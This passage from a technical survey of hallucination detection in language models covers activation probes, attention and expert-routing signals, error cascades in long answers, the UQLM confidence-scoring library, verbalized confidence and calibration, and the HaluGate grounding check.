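Training also has to allow for false names and dates in which only some tokens are wrong. The usual penalty for a wrong prediction is the cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the label is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "supported". Suppose the probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, and the date is false. Penalising each token separately gives a total of 8.4, nearly all of it from the three tokens that contain no mistake. Penalising only the highest score gives 0.11, because the probe has already found the error. If the date were true, the penalty on that score would be 2.3, and training would push the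 score of "02" down.

Obeso and colleagues combine the two penalties:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s).

The first sum runs over tokens and the second over entities, y is the label, and CE is the cross-entropy. The weight aᵢ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because background tokens would otherwise outweigh the entity tokens. The value of ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. The token penalty gives the probe a steady training signal at first, and the entity penalty later lets it focus on the most informative token.

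A linear probe reads the model's activations without changing them. The second version adds LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, small trainable matrices inserted into the layers below the probe. Training adjusts them so that true and false entities become easier to tell apart. But the model also uses these activations to produce the text, so the adapters can change what it writes.

A penalty limits this side effect by keeping the model's next-token probabilities close to their original values. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. With detection and this penalty weighted equally, Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.890 on LongFact, compared with 0.854 for the linear probe. The divergence was only 0.005, and a GPT-4.1 judge slightly preferred the altered model's answers to the original's.

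### How many false entities the probes catch

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with about 25,000 labelled answers for training. This table gives the results for the larger model. The percentages are recall, the share of hallucinations caught, when the threshold is set to flag 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: long factual answers | 0.714 (39%) | 0.867 (65%) | 0.905 (72%) |
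| HealthBench: long medical answers | 0.604 (26%) | 0.873 (65%) | 0.906 (71%) |
| TriviaQA: short trivia answers | 0.810 (55%) | 0.948 (86%) | 0.983 (95%) |
| MATH: worked mathematics problems | 0.793 (40%) | 0.864 (69%) | 0.875 (65%) |

The training data contained no HealthBench or MATH questions. Mathematical solutions rarely contain entities in the usual sense, so for MATH the researchers tested whether the highest token score in the whole answer predicted a wrong result.

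The probes have their largest lead on long answers. Their advantage on short answers is less clear, at least for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. With that model, the entropy of the next-token probabilities beat the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.938 against 0.918), and semantic entropy was slightly ahead of it on MATH. The LoRA probe was the only method that led in every comparison.

The comparison on long answers also favors the probes. Semantic entropy uses no labelled examples, and the researchers had to adapt it because it was designed for short answers. In addition, one labelling system supplied both the training and test labels. If that system tends to mark obscure names as false, a probe can learn this tendency and score higher on the test as a result. This alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.19 in AUROC, but a test set labelled by people would give a more reliable figure.

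In an answer with 40 true entities and 10 false ones, the LoRA probe would flag about seven of the false ones and four of the true ones at the threshold in the table. These flags could help a reader decide what to look up, but Obeso and colleagues do not consider the probe reliable enough for deployment.

In one experiment, a probe scored each token as Llama 3.3 70B answered short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. When a score passed a threshold, the system stopped the model and substituted "I don't know". Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy on the attempted questions, but thresholds strict enough to meaningfully reduce false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

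A more complex probe may not help much at a fixed false-alarm rate. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same kind of labelled data to train a small neural network in place of the linear formula. On LongFact answers from Qwen2.5 7B, AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.953, but recall at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%. Their accuracy figures also match the AUROC figures to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error, so the AUROC gain needs confirmation.

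### Moving a probe to other text and other models

Long answers are expensive to label, but training on trivia questions instead worked poorly. On long answers, linear probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long ones, however many short examples they had. Probes trained on long answers did better on short ones, scoring less than 0.05 below probes trained on short answers.

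A probe can also flag errors in text that a different model wrote. The researchers trained LoRA probes on five models and passed each model's answers through the other four. AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. When the Llama probe is applied to an answer from Mistral, the activations come from Llama processing Mistral's words. The probe must therefore be responding partly to whether Llama recognises the facts, and not only to Mistral's uncertainty when it wrote the answer.

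A high probe score may mean that a name is unfamiliar to the model reading the text, which is evidence against the name but doesn't prove it was made up. Two results fit this explanation. Probes on larger models did better, though they also had more adapter parameters. Every probe also did worse on text written by larger models, which contains more true facts that a smaller model has never learned.

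Earlier probes were trained without correctness labels. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict whether a question would have high or low semantic entropy. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, computed the entropy, and recorded the activations from one additional answer. They split the questions into a high and a low group, choosing the threshold that kept the values within each group as close together as possible. After training, the probe needs only one answer. It can also work from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, with slightly lower accuracy.

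To test whether the probe detected uncertainty rather than some incidental feature, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers to its trivia questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained without passages.

On tasks included in the training data, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On other tasks they did better, by 2 to 10 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

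Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the better transfer. First, semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the model's activations should reflect it more directly than they reflect agreement with an outside answer key, which can contain errors. In support of this, they found that probes predicted high semantic entropy more accurately than they predicted correctness. Second, a probe trained on correctness may learn shortcuts specific to its training set, such as that the model does well on one subject, and these fail on other data.

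A probe trained to predict semantic entropy can still rely on shortcuts. On a biomedical test with many yes-or-no questions, it could do well just by recognising the question type, because such questions allow few different answers. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

The entity probes were trained on correctness labels and still transferred to medicine and mathematics. Their training data was much more varied than a few question-answering datasets, so the probes may have had fewer shortcuts to learn. No one has settled this with a direct comparison; Obeso and colleagues did not include semantic entropy probes among their baselines.

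### Why activations can hold information that the output lacks

Liang and colleagues describe four points at which one can observe a model's uncertainty, in the order in which the computation reaches them:

1. **Component updates.** Each layer contains attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms it. Each component adds its own contribution to a running total.
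2. **The hidden state.** This is the total itself, the list of activations that a probe normally reads.
3. **Token probabilities.** The model converts the final hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.
4. **Meanings.** Grouping sampled answers by meaning gives the probabilities that semantic entropy uses.

Each step loses information that cannot be recovered from its result. Adding the components hides how much each one contributed, and grouping by meaning discards the wording. The model also rescales the hidden state to a standard size before computing probabilities, so hidden states of (3, 4) and (6, 8) become the same vector and yield identical probabilities. A probe that reads the hidden state before rescaling can tell these two apart, which no method that reads only the output can do.

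In one example, a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question all agree on a wrong number, so semantic entropy is low. But the model's hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

Whether the lost information helps to predict errors is an empirical matter. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on features from each point, and gave each classifier the features from all later points too. These are the AUROC values for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on trivia, questions about less famous subjects (PopQA) and multiple-choice exams (MMLU):

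| Features available up to | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings, from 20 sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| + hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| + component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The hidden state improves detection only slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, adding all the inner features raised AUROC from 0.882 to 0.900, and the other two models gained less. The benefit was greatest for errors that the model made with high confidence, which users are least likely to question.

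Some of the information that seems hidden from the token probabilities is also in the part of the hidden state that influences them. A classifier could predict correctness well from only the part that barely influences the probabilities, but adding that part to the rest of the hidden state brought almost no improvement.

These were all short questions. Obeso and colleagues likewise found little difference between a linear probe and semantic entropy on trivia with Llama 3.1 8B (0.918 and 0.910). The probe did much better mainly on long answers, where repeated samples are hard to compare, so its advantage there may come as much from that difficulty as from any hidden information in the activations.

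### Reading attention and expert routing

Two studies from 2026 use signals from the first of the four points. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how narrowly each attention head concentrates. A head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the T tokens it can see, and if H is the entropy of those weights, its divergence from an even spread is

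D = ln T − H.

With 100 tokens, D is 0 for a head that weights them all equally and 4.6 for one that puts all its weight on a single token. Averaging D over the answer gives one number per head, and a small probe learns how to combine these numbers.

With Mistral 7B on questions that require several facts (HotpotQA), the probe scored 0.78, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. The baseline figures come from another paper, so part of the gap could be due to differences in the questions or grading. On trivia with Llama 3.2 3B, a probe on ordinary hidden states did slightly better than this probe (0.850 compared with 0.835). The training and test questions came from the same dataset each time, so these results don't show how well the signal transfers to other datasets.

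Narrow attention shows that the model is relying on something specific, which can be the wrong thing. As van Dijk points out, concentrated attention reflects confidence, not necessarily correctness. The probe works because it has learned from labelled answers how confidence and correctness usually relate.

The second study concerns mixture-of-experts models, a common design among large open models. Each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In Gemma 4 26B, for example, the router picks eight of 128 experts, and one more is always active. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) reasoned in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* that a router that spreads its choice widely, or experts whose outputs disagree, might indicate gaps in the model's knowledge.

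The InnerExpert detector combines six routing signals with attention and hidden-state scores. It was trained on news questions from 2024 and 2025, with another language model as the judge, and tested on news questions from the first half of 2026 and four other datasets. The best version's AUROC for whole answers, averaged over all five datasets, was 0.91 with Gemma and 0.88 with OLMoE, a smaller model. Semantic entropy from five samples reached 0.58 with Gemma and 0.77 with OLMoE.

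Picking out the false tokens within an answer was harder, with averages of about 0.75 on both models. The answers were at most 65 tokens long, so these results don't yet show that the method works on a page of text.

It is uncertain how much the routing signals contribute. HaluNet, a trained detector that doesn't use them, scored 0.90 with Gemma, nearly the same as InnerExpert. Individual routing signals were also inconsistent across models. The entropy of the router's choice was barely better than chance with OLMoE (0.57) and well below chance with Gemma (0.33), where errors were more common when the router was more decisive. An auditor therefore can't assume that a pattern found in one model, such as an undecided router indicating a doubtful answer, will hold in another.

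InnerExpert needs only one generated answer, but collecting and processing all its signals made generation about three times slower. A linear probe on the hidden state adds almost no time.

### After the first false claim

Once a model has written a false date in a long answer, it continues as if the date were given. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied what then happens to uncertainty scores in answers to the LongFact++ prompts. A Claude model with web search checked the claims in those answers.

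The method compares the model with a stronger one that reads the same text. For each possible next token x, let p(x) be the model's probability, r(x) the stronger model's, and

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln r(x).

The average of δ, weighted by p, is the KL divergence between the two models. The average of δ² splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = KL² + Var[δ].

Chakrabarti calls the first part bias (squared) and the second part risk. Bias is the models' average disagreement, and risk is how unevenly that disagreement falls on the possible tokens.

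Suppose the model gives one year a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, while the stronger model gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The two values of δ are −0.05 and 3.91. Their weighted average is 0.15, so the squared bias is 0.02, but the variance is 0.75. The two models' probabilities are close for the likely year but differ by a factor of 50 for the unlikely one, which the weaker model will still write one time in twenty.

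The entropy of the weaker model's probabilities is 0.20 nats here. It would still be 0.20 nats if the stronger model assigned the same probabilities and the variance were zero. Entropy alone therefore can't determine this variance, although the two may rise together, as they do at the start of a false claim.

After the first false claim, entropy fades faster than disagreement between models. When four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were compared with the 14-billion-parameter version, entropy jumped at the first false claim and lost half of that jump in less than one token. The average disagreement with the larger model took about three tokens to fall by half, and its spread (the square root of the variance) took three to five. Entropy still faded faster than the other two measures when the reference was DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different family.

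This difference lasts only a few tokens. For Qwen3 4B, the spread was 0.84 before the false claim, peaked at 1.96 and settled at 0.88. Entropy rose from 0.42 to 1.25 and settled at 0.53, which is further above its starting level in relative terms. There is good evidence for a brief confident stretch after an error, but these levels give less support to the idea that risk remains high through the rest of the answer.

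Models tend to make more errors after an earlier error. Among answers that contained both true and false claims, Qwen3 8B got the next claim wrong 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one. Some of that difference may arise because parts of an answer cover harder topics. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%.

Chakrabarti also computed semantic entropy for the false claims and found it was 28 to 34% lower for those that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. With Qwen3 8B, the average was 0.167 nats for the later claims and 0.255 for the first. A threshold chosen to catch first errors would therefore miss a larger share of the later ones, which were also far more numerous (10,900 against 2,858 across the four models). The comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't measure how well semantic entropy separates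 them from true ones.

Part of the drop may come from the way the study computed semantic entropy. It sorted 25 other answers to the same prompt into those that support the claim, contradict it or do neither. If an answer names the judge in an invented court case, the other answers won't mention that judge. All 25 then fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all 25 confirmed the name. SelfCheckGPT, which counts missing support as a warning, would give the claim a high score. Chakrabarti expects SelfCheckGPT to share the weakness but leaves the direct test to later work.

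An experiment tested whether risk helps to cause the errors. When the stronger model strongly favoured a token that the weaker one had underrated, the system changed the weaker model's probabilities over the next few tokens. It used

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)),

where μ is the average disagreement. The squared term makes tokens less likely the further their δ lies from that average, and ν is set to keep the average itself unchanged. The result has the same bias as before and less risk.

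The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74% in six models from three families. For Qwen3 8B, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. Answer length stayed the same and the number of claims changed by less than 10%, so the models did not just say less.

The result supports a causal role for risk, but it is an upper bound on what a practical system could achieve. The stronger model has to run alongside the weaker one to supply δ at every step, so the formula still uses the stronger model's information about which tokens are implausible. Someone who has the stronger model could use it to write the answer instead. Chakrabarti also picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and four of the six tests used only 20 to 23 answers.

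The title's claim about size also needs qualification. In answers to LongFact++ prompts, the false-claim rate of Qwen3 32B rises from about 11% at the start to 28% at the end, while that of the 0.6-billion-parameter model rises from 63% to 72%. The larger model deteriorates more but is far more accurate throughout. All the models were open, had at most 32 billion parameters and ran without extended reasoning. It is unclear whether the pattern continues in the much larger systems now in use.

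Like Chen and colleagues, Chakrabarti concludes that a detector needs some reference from outside the model. For the entity probes, that reference was a set of web-checked labels, and the tests included false entities from every part of a long answer. But the published scores don't separate first errors from later ones, so whether probes lose less accuracy after a first error is still untested.

### What an operator needs to run a probe

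Probes need white-box access, so for closed models, only the provider could run them. They also need training labels. Semantic entropy probes get theirs from repeated sampling, which gives a weaker target, while the entity probes needed a search-equipped model to check thousands of long answers.

A probe's weights fit one layer of one model. If the developer retrains the model, the same activation may represent something else, so the operator has to train the probe again and recheck its threshold, but may be able to reuse the labelled text. When Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral Small 24B on answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, it performed within 0.02 AUROC of its usual level. They have released their datasets.

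An auditor who sees only the text of a closed model's answers could run that text through an open model fitted with a probe. The transfer results make this plausible, but they come from tests on text written by other open models. Detection was weakest when the probed model was small and the text came from a larger one, which would usually be the case in an audit of a leading commercial system.

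## UQLM: scoring answers from models reached only through an API

Many organisations send questions to a language model through a provider's API (application programming interface) and get text back, but cannot inspect the model itself, so they cannot use probes. UQLM (Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models) is a free Python library that works in this setting. It sends the questions to the model and gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, without needing a reference answer. A higher score means more confidence, the reverse of an uncertainty score, so a detector built on UQLM flags answers that score below its threshold.

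A team at CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health insurance company, built the library. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a tool for smaller teams and developers who need to check answers as a system produces them, in fields such as healthcare, law and finance. Operators can also run the scores before launch to find the kinds of question a system handles worst. The developers own CVS Health stock, and two of them ran the main evaluation.

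### Four families of scores

The agreement scores, which the developers call black-box, compare the answer that the user will see with m more answers to the same question. One of them, non-contradiction probability, uses an entailment model like the one that groups answers for semantic entropy. Let cⱼ be the probability that the original answer and sample j contradict each other, averaged over both orders of the pair. Then

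NCP = 1 − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)/m.

If four of five samples agree with the original (cⱼ = 0.02 each) and one contradicts it (0.95), the confidence is 0.79. A vague answer and a precise one don't contradict each other, so this score should treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as a match, whereas semantic entropy raised a false alarm. The library also offers semantic entropy, rescaled from 0 to 1.

The token-probability scores use the single answer that the model has already given. One is the geometric mean of its L token probabilities,

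LNTP = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L),

and another is simply the lowest of them. If a four-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the mean is 0.62 and the minimum is 0.2. The library calls these white-box scores, although they need only what the opening section called gray-box access.

A judge is a language model that reads a question with a proposed answer and rates the answer. UQLM prompts the judge to rate how likely the answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100, then divides the rating by 100 to get a score from 0 to 1. The prompt includes two examples, a rating of 4 for "Benjamin Franklin" as the first US president and 99 for "4" as the sum of 2 and 2. Users can choose coarser scales, down to correct or incorrect, or combine the ratings of several judges. When a model judges its own answer, the rating depends on the same training that produced the answer. Using a second model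 as the judge adds some outside information, but that model may have learned the same misconception.

The ensemble is a weighted average of any of these scores,

s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. To tune it, the user supplies questions with ideal answers. The program collects and grades the model's own answers, then searches for the weights that give the best AUROC or another chosen measure. Unless the user provides a grading function, the model under test does the grading, by comparing its answers with the answer key. It is worth checking a sample of those grades by hand, because mistakes in them carry over into the weights. Users without an answer key can take a ready-made ensemble of exact matches, non-contradiction and self-judging.

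UQLM's *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, the library's documentation page, rates the time and money that each family adds:

| Family | Added latency | Added cost | Works with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | Medium to high | High | Any model |
| Token probabilities of one answer | Minimal | None | Models that return token probabilities |
| Judge | Low to medium | Low to high, depending on the number of judges | Any model |
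| Ensemble | Depends on the scores in it | Depends on the scores in it | Depends on the scores in it |

UQLM has separate scoring methods for long texts, which split an answer into claims, check each claim against new samples, and can delete claims that score too low. The documentation lists their latency as high to very high.

### How well the scores find errors

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) tested the library on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks: two of open factual questions (NQ-Open and PopQA), two of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), and two of multiple-choice questions (CSQA and AI2-ARC). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered the questions. For each question, the researchers drew 15 extra answers at temperature 1, and three models judged the original answer.

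The tuned ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Picking the best single score with hindsight made the comparison harder for the ensemble, but the ensemble also had an advantage because it learned its weights from graded answers to the same benchmark. The higher of the two AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 and was above 0.8 in 19 combinations.

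The researchers also compared detectors by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (here, the share of accepted answers that are right) and R is recall (the share of right answers that the detector accepts). The ensemble had the highest F1 in 16 of 24 cases. But F1 is a weak measure of error detection when a model is nearly always right. On AI2-ARC with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the best detector had a precision of 0.95, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.97. If a model is right 95% of the time, a detector that accepts every answer gets the same figures.

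Among single scores, an agreement score had the best AUROC in 11 combinations, a judge in eight and a token-probability score in five. GPT-3.5 did not return token probabilities, so token-probability scores were available for only 18 of the 24 combinations. The two agreement scores based on entailment models, non-contradiction and rescaled semantic entropy, usually did better than the other agreement scores. A judge needs to be good at the task it is judging. GPT-4o was the best judge in 19 combinations, and it also answered the questions more accurately than the other three models on all six benchmarks. GPT-3.5 was barely better than chance at judging GSM8K answers, whichever model had written them.

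Filtering out low-confidence answers raised accuracy in most cases. Gemini 1.0 Pro got only 15% of the PopQA questions right, but 69% of its answers that scored above 0.6 on the best agreement score were correct. Since only 150 of its 1,000 answers were right, at most about 217 can have passed the filter, so the system would have withheld at least 78% of all answers. On GSM8K, filtering by the best token-probability score at the same threshold raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55% to 81%. An accuracy of 55% is low for GPT-4o on school arithmetic, probably because of how the test asked for the answers. Detection may work differently when a model writes out its reasoning.

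Agreement scores failed most clearly for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the multiple-choice tests. Its samples matched the original answer 99% of the time on CSQA and virtually always on AI2-ARC, so the scores barely varied. Their AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.56, and filtering answers by them did not improve accuracy. The geometric mean of the token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AI2-ARC, so it separated right from wrong answers even though the model's choices hardly ever changed. More samples helped where answers varied. With GPT-4o on CSQA, the AUROC of the agreement scores rose from 0.54–0.57 with one extra answer to 0.75–0.80 with 15.

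The four models date from 2022 to 2024, and Google retired Gemini 1.0 Pro while the experiments were running. Unlike today's leading models, none was trained to reason at length before answering. The ranking of scores changed between benchmarks, so it will probably change again with a newer model.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model for its own confidence takes less computation. The confidence can be a written number or P(True), the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when shown its answer. UQLM includes P(True), which requires token probabilities and one extra generation per answer.

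Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested a close variant at Amazon. After the model answers, a prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the confidence is

c = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of the probability assigned to irrelevant tokens.

On trivia questions, this check ranked the answers of five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters fairly well, with AUROC values between 0.75 and 0.86. But calibration was poor, with expected calibration errors between 0.18 and 0.41. Confidence tended to be near 0 or 1.

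Xie and colleagues blame reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Suppose there are two possible answers to a type of question, and the first is right 70% of the time. Ordinary training on examples minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.7. Under reinforcement learning with one point for each right answer, a model that gives the first answer with probability p expects a reward of

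0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which is highest at p = 1. The best policy is always to give the first answer, and the probabilities no longer show that it is wrong 30% of the time.

An experiment supports this account. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B further on the same questions using three methods. Supervised training on correct examples raised its average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and a related preference-based method made its confidence less reliable. The training questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the test questions, so the improvement could be smaller elsewhere. After supervised training, the system got 95% of the possible accuracy gain on trivia with 58% of the searches by looking up documents only when its confidence was low.

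The confidence scores that a model writes out are often unreliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones much better.

Some large models do considerably better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 new multiple-choice questions, asking for an answer and a probability each time. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The paper uses the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the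 stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the 25% guesser. The worst of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and stated either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but scored 0.121 at high effort.

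The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 shows that it was less confident on many of the questions it got wrong. Some of that distinction may have been easy to make, because a quarter of the questions are openly unanswerable. Every question also has a single right option, so the test doesn't measure stated confidence when several answers are valid.

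A model whose stated confidence is poorly calibrated may still contain the information needed to estimate its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction in a model's activations carries a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy, while stated confidence follows another direction almost at right angles to it, so a change along one has almost no effect along the other. Using the internal estimate to steer stated confidence substantially reduced calibration error in every model tested.

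Training can also improve stated confidence. In reasoning models, stated confidence clusters in a narrow range, and reinforcement learning meant to improve it rarely samples values outside that range. The method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first trains the model to use a broader range, with targets taken from its own repeated attempts at each problem. This improved both calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks. But steering and retraining both require control of the model, so a customer who reaches it only through an API can't use either to improve its stated confidence.

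### When the API returns no token probabilities

Microsoft's documentation from the time of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini lists token probabilities, temperature and top-p among the settings that reasoning models do not support. An auditor can still ask such a model the same question repeatedly, but can't raise the temperature to make the answers vary more.

Support for token probabilities has been patchy on later models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of each token they chose, but that requests for two or more alternatives per token ended in a server error. The probabilities of the chosen tokens are enough to compute the geometric mean and the minimum. The Yes/No check needs at least two alternatives per token because it compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return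 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still gave an error. The requests quoted in the thread also switch reasoning off, and scores collected that way may not apply to the same model with reasoning on.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page describes an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities. Most unsupported settings produce no error message, so a developer may not notice that the probabilities are missing. Each call returns exactly one answer, so 15 samples take 15 calls.

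An auditor without token probabilities can still use repeated answers, judges and stated confidence. Repeated answers may be the weakest of these for a reasoning model. Each answer requires a long and costly chain of reasoning, and if reinforcement learning has concentrated the model's probabilities on one answer, as Xie and colleagues argue, the repeated answers will seldom differ. Agreement scores would then fail as they did with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the auditor would have no token probabilities to use instead.

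### Training a classifier on local answers

An operator who wants to know whether any of these scores works has to test it on questions with known answers. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, use those labelled questions to train a classifier that predicts whether an answer is right. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the labelled questions into a training set and a reference set.
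2. For each training question, compute existing scores, such as stated confidence and semantic entropy.
3. Find the 20 most similar questions in the reference set. Record how similar each one is and whether the model answered it correctly, along with the mean and standard deviation of both.
4. Fit a simple classifier to these numbers, either a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) or a random forest (a combination of many decision trees).

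A new answer goes through steps 2 and 3, and the classifier then returns the probability that the answer is correct. This adds very little computation to the original scoring.

The similar questions add information that agreement scores lack. Suppose a model consistently misreads one clause of an insurance policy and has answered only four of the 20 nearest questions correctly. Its repeated answers to a new question about the clause may all agree, but the classifier can use the past errors to lower its confidence. This partly answers Chen and colleagues' objection that consistency alone can't establish truth, because the labels come from outside the model.

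These are the results for GPT-4.1. The agreement column shows the best of several scores, including semantic entropy, computed from 20 samples. In the last three columns, lower is better.

| Questions | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: classifier | Calibration error: stated | Calibration error: stated, rescaled | Calibration error: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
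| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.040 |

Across GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, the classifier had a higher AUROC than the best untrained score in 11 of 12 cases, by 0.013 to 0.074. It also came first in all three tests with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model. Mbacke and colleagues report the better of their two classifiers each time, which may exaggerate the smallest gains. Even where the gain is small, the classifier is useful because the operator doesn't have to guess which untrained score to use. The best one varies greatly with the task. Stated confidence did much better than agreement on the multiple-choice science questions of SciQ and much worse on SimpleQA.

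For calibration alone, a much simpler method called rescaling is often enough. It divides the log-odds of the stated confidence by one constant, fitted on labelled answers. A constant of 3, for example, turns 95% into 73%. Over the 12 GPT-4.1 cases, the classifier had the lower calibration error in six and rescaling in five, with one tie. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't improve the AUROC. It also left a large calibration error on SimpleQA with the full-size model.

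A cheaper version of the classifier uses stated confidence and the similar questions, without repeated samples. With GPT-4.1, it scored 0.735 on Natural Questions, better than either untrained score, but 0.667 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.769 for agreement among samples.

The labelled datasets came from public benchmarks and had 4,326 to 10,000 questions each. An organisation that has graded only a few hundred answers from its own system can't count on the same gains, because the 20 nearest questions in a set that small may have little to do with the new one. Mbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough data to find good matches, and that each new task needs its own classifier.

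## HaluGate: checking an answer against the documents it was given

Many deployed systems search a collection of documents, or call a tool such as a database, and add the result to the prompt before the model answers. Engineers call the search version retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The answer is supposed to match the added text, which gives these systems a reference that the earlier detectors lacked. A grounding check compares the answer with that text and does not measure how unsure the model was.

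HaluGate is a grounding check in vLLM Semantic Router, open-source software that sits between users and models and chooses which model handles each request. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* introduced HaluGate in December 2025.

### From request to warning

In the announcement's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The model calls a tool, which returns construction dates of 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres. But the model's answer gives 1950 and 500 metres.

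HaluGate first decides whether a request needs checking, using a small classifier called Sentinel that estimates whether the user wants facts. The developers trained Sentinel on 50,000 examples to separate factual questions from story prompts, programming tasks and requests for opinions. The Eiffel Tower question scores 0.87, above the default threshold of 0.6, so HaluGate checks the answer. It would skip the check for a poem, because poems are full of statements that no document supports.

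A second classifier, the Detector, receives the tool result, the question and the answer as one text. It gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported, flags tokens that score above 0.8, and merges neighbouring flagged tokens into spans. Here it marks "1950" and "500 meters" but not "Paris", which the tool result confirms.

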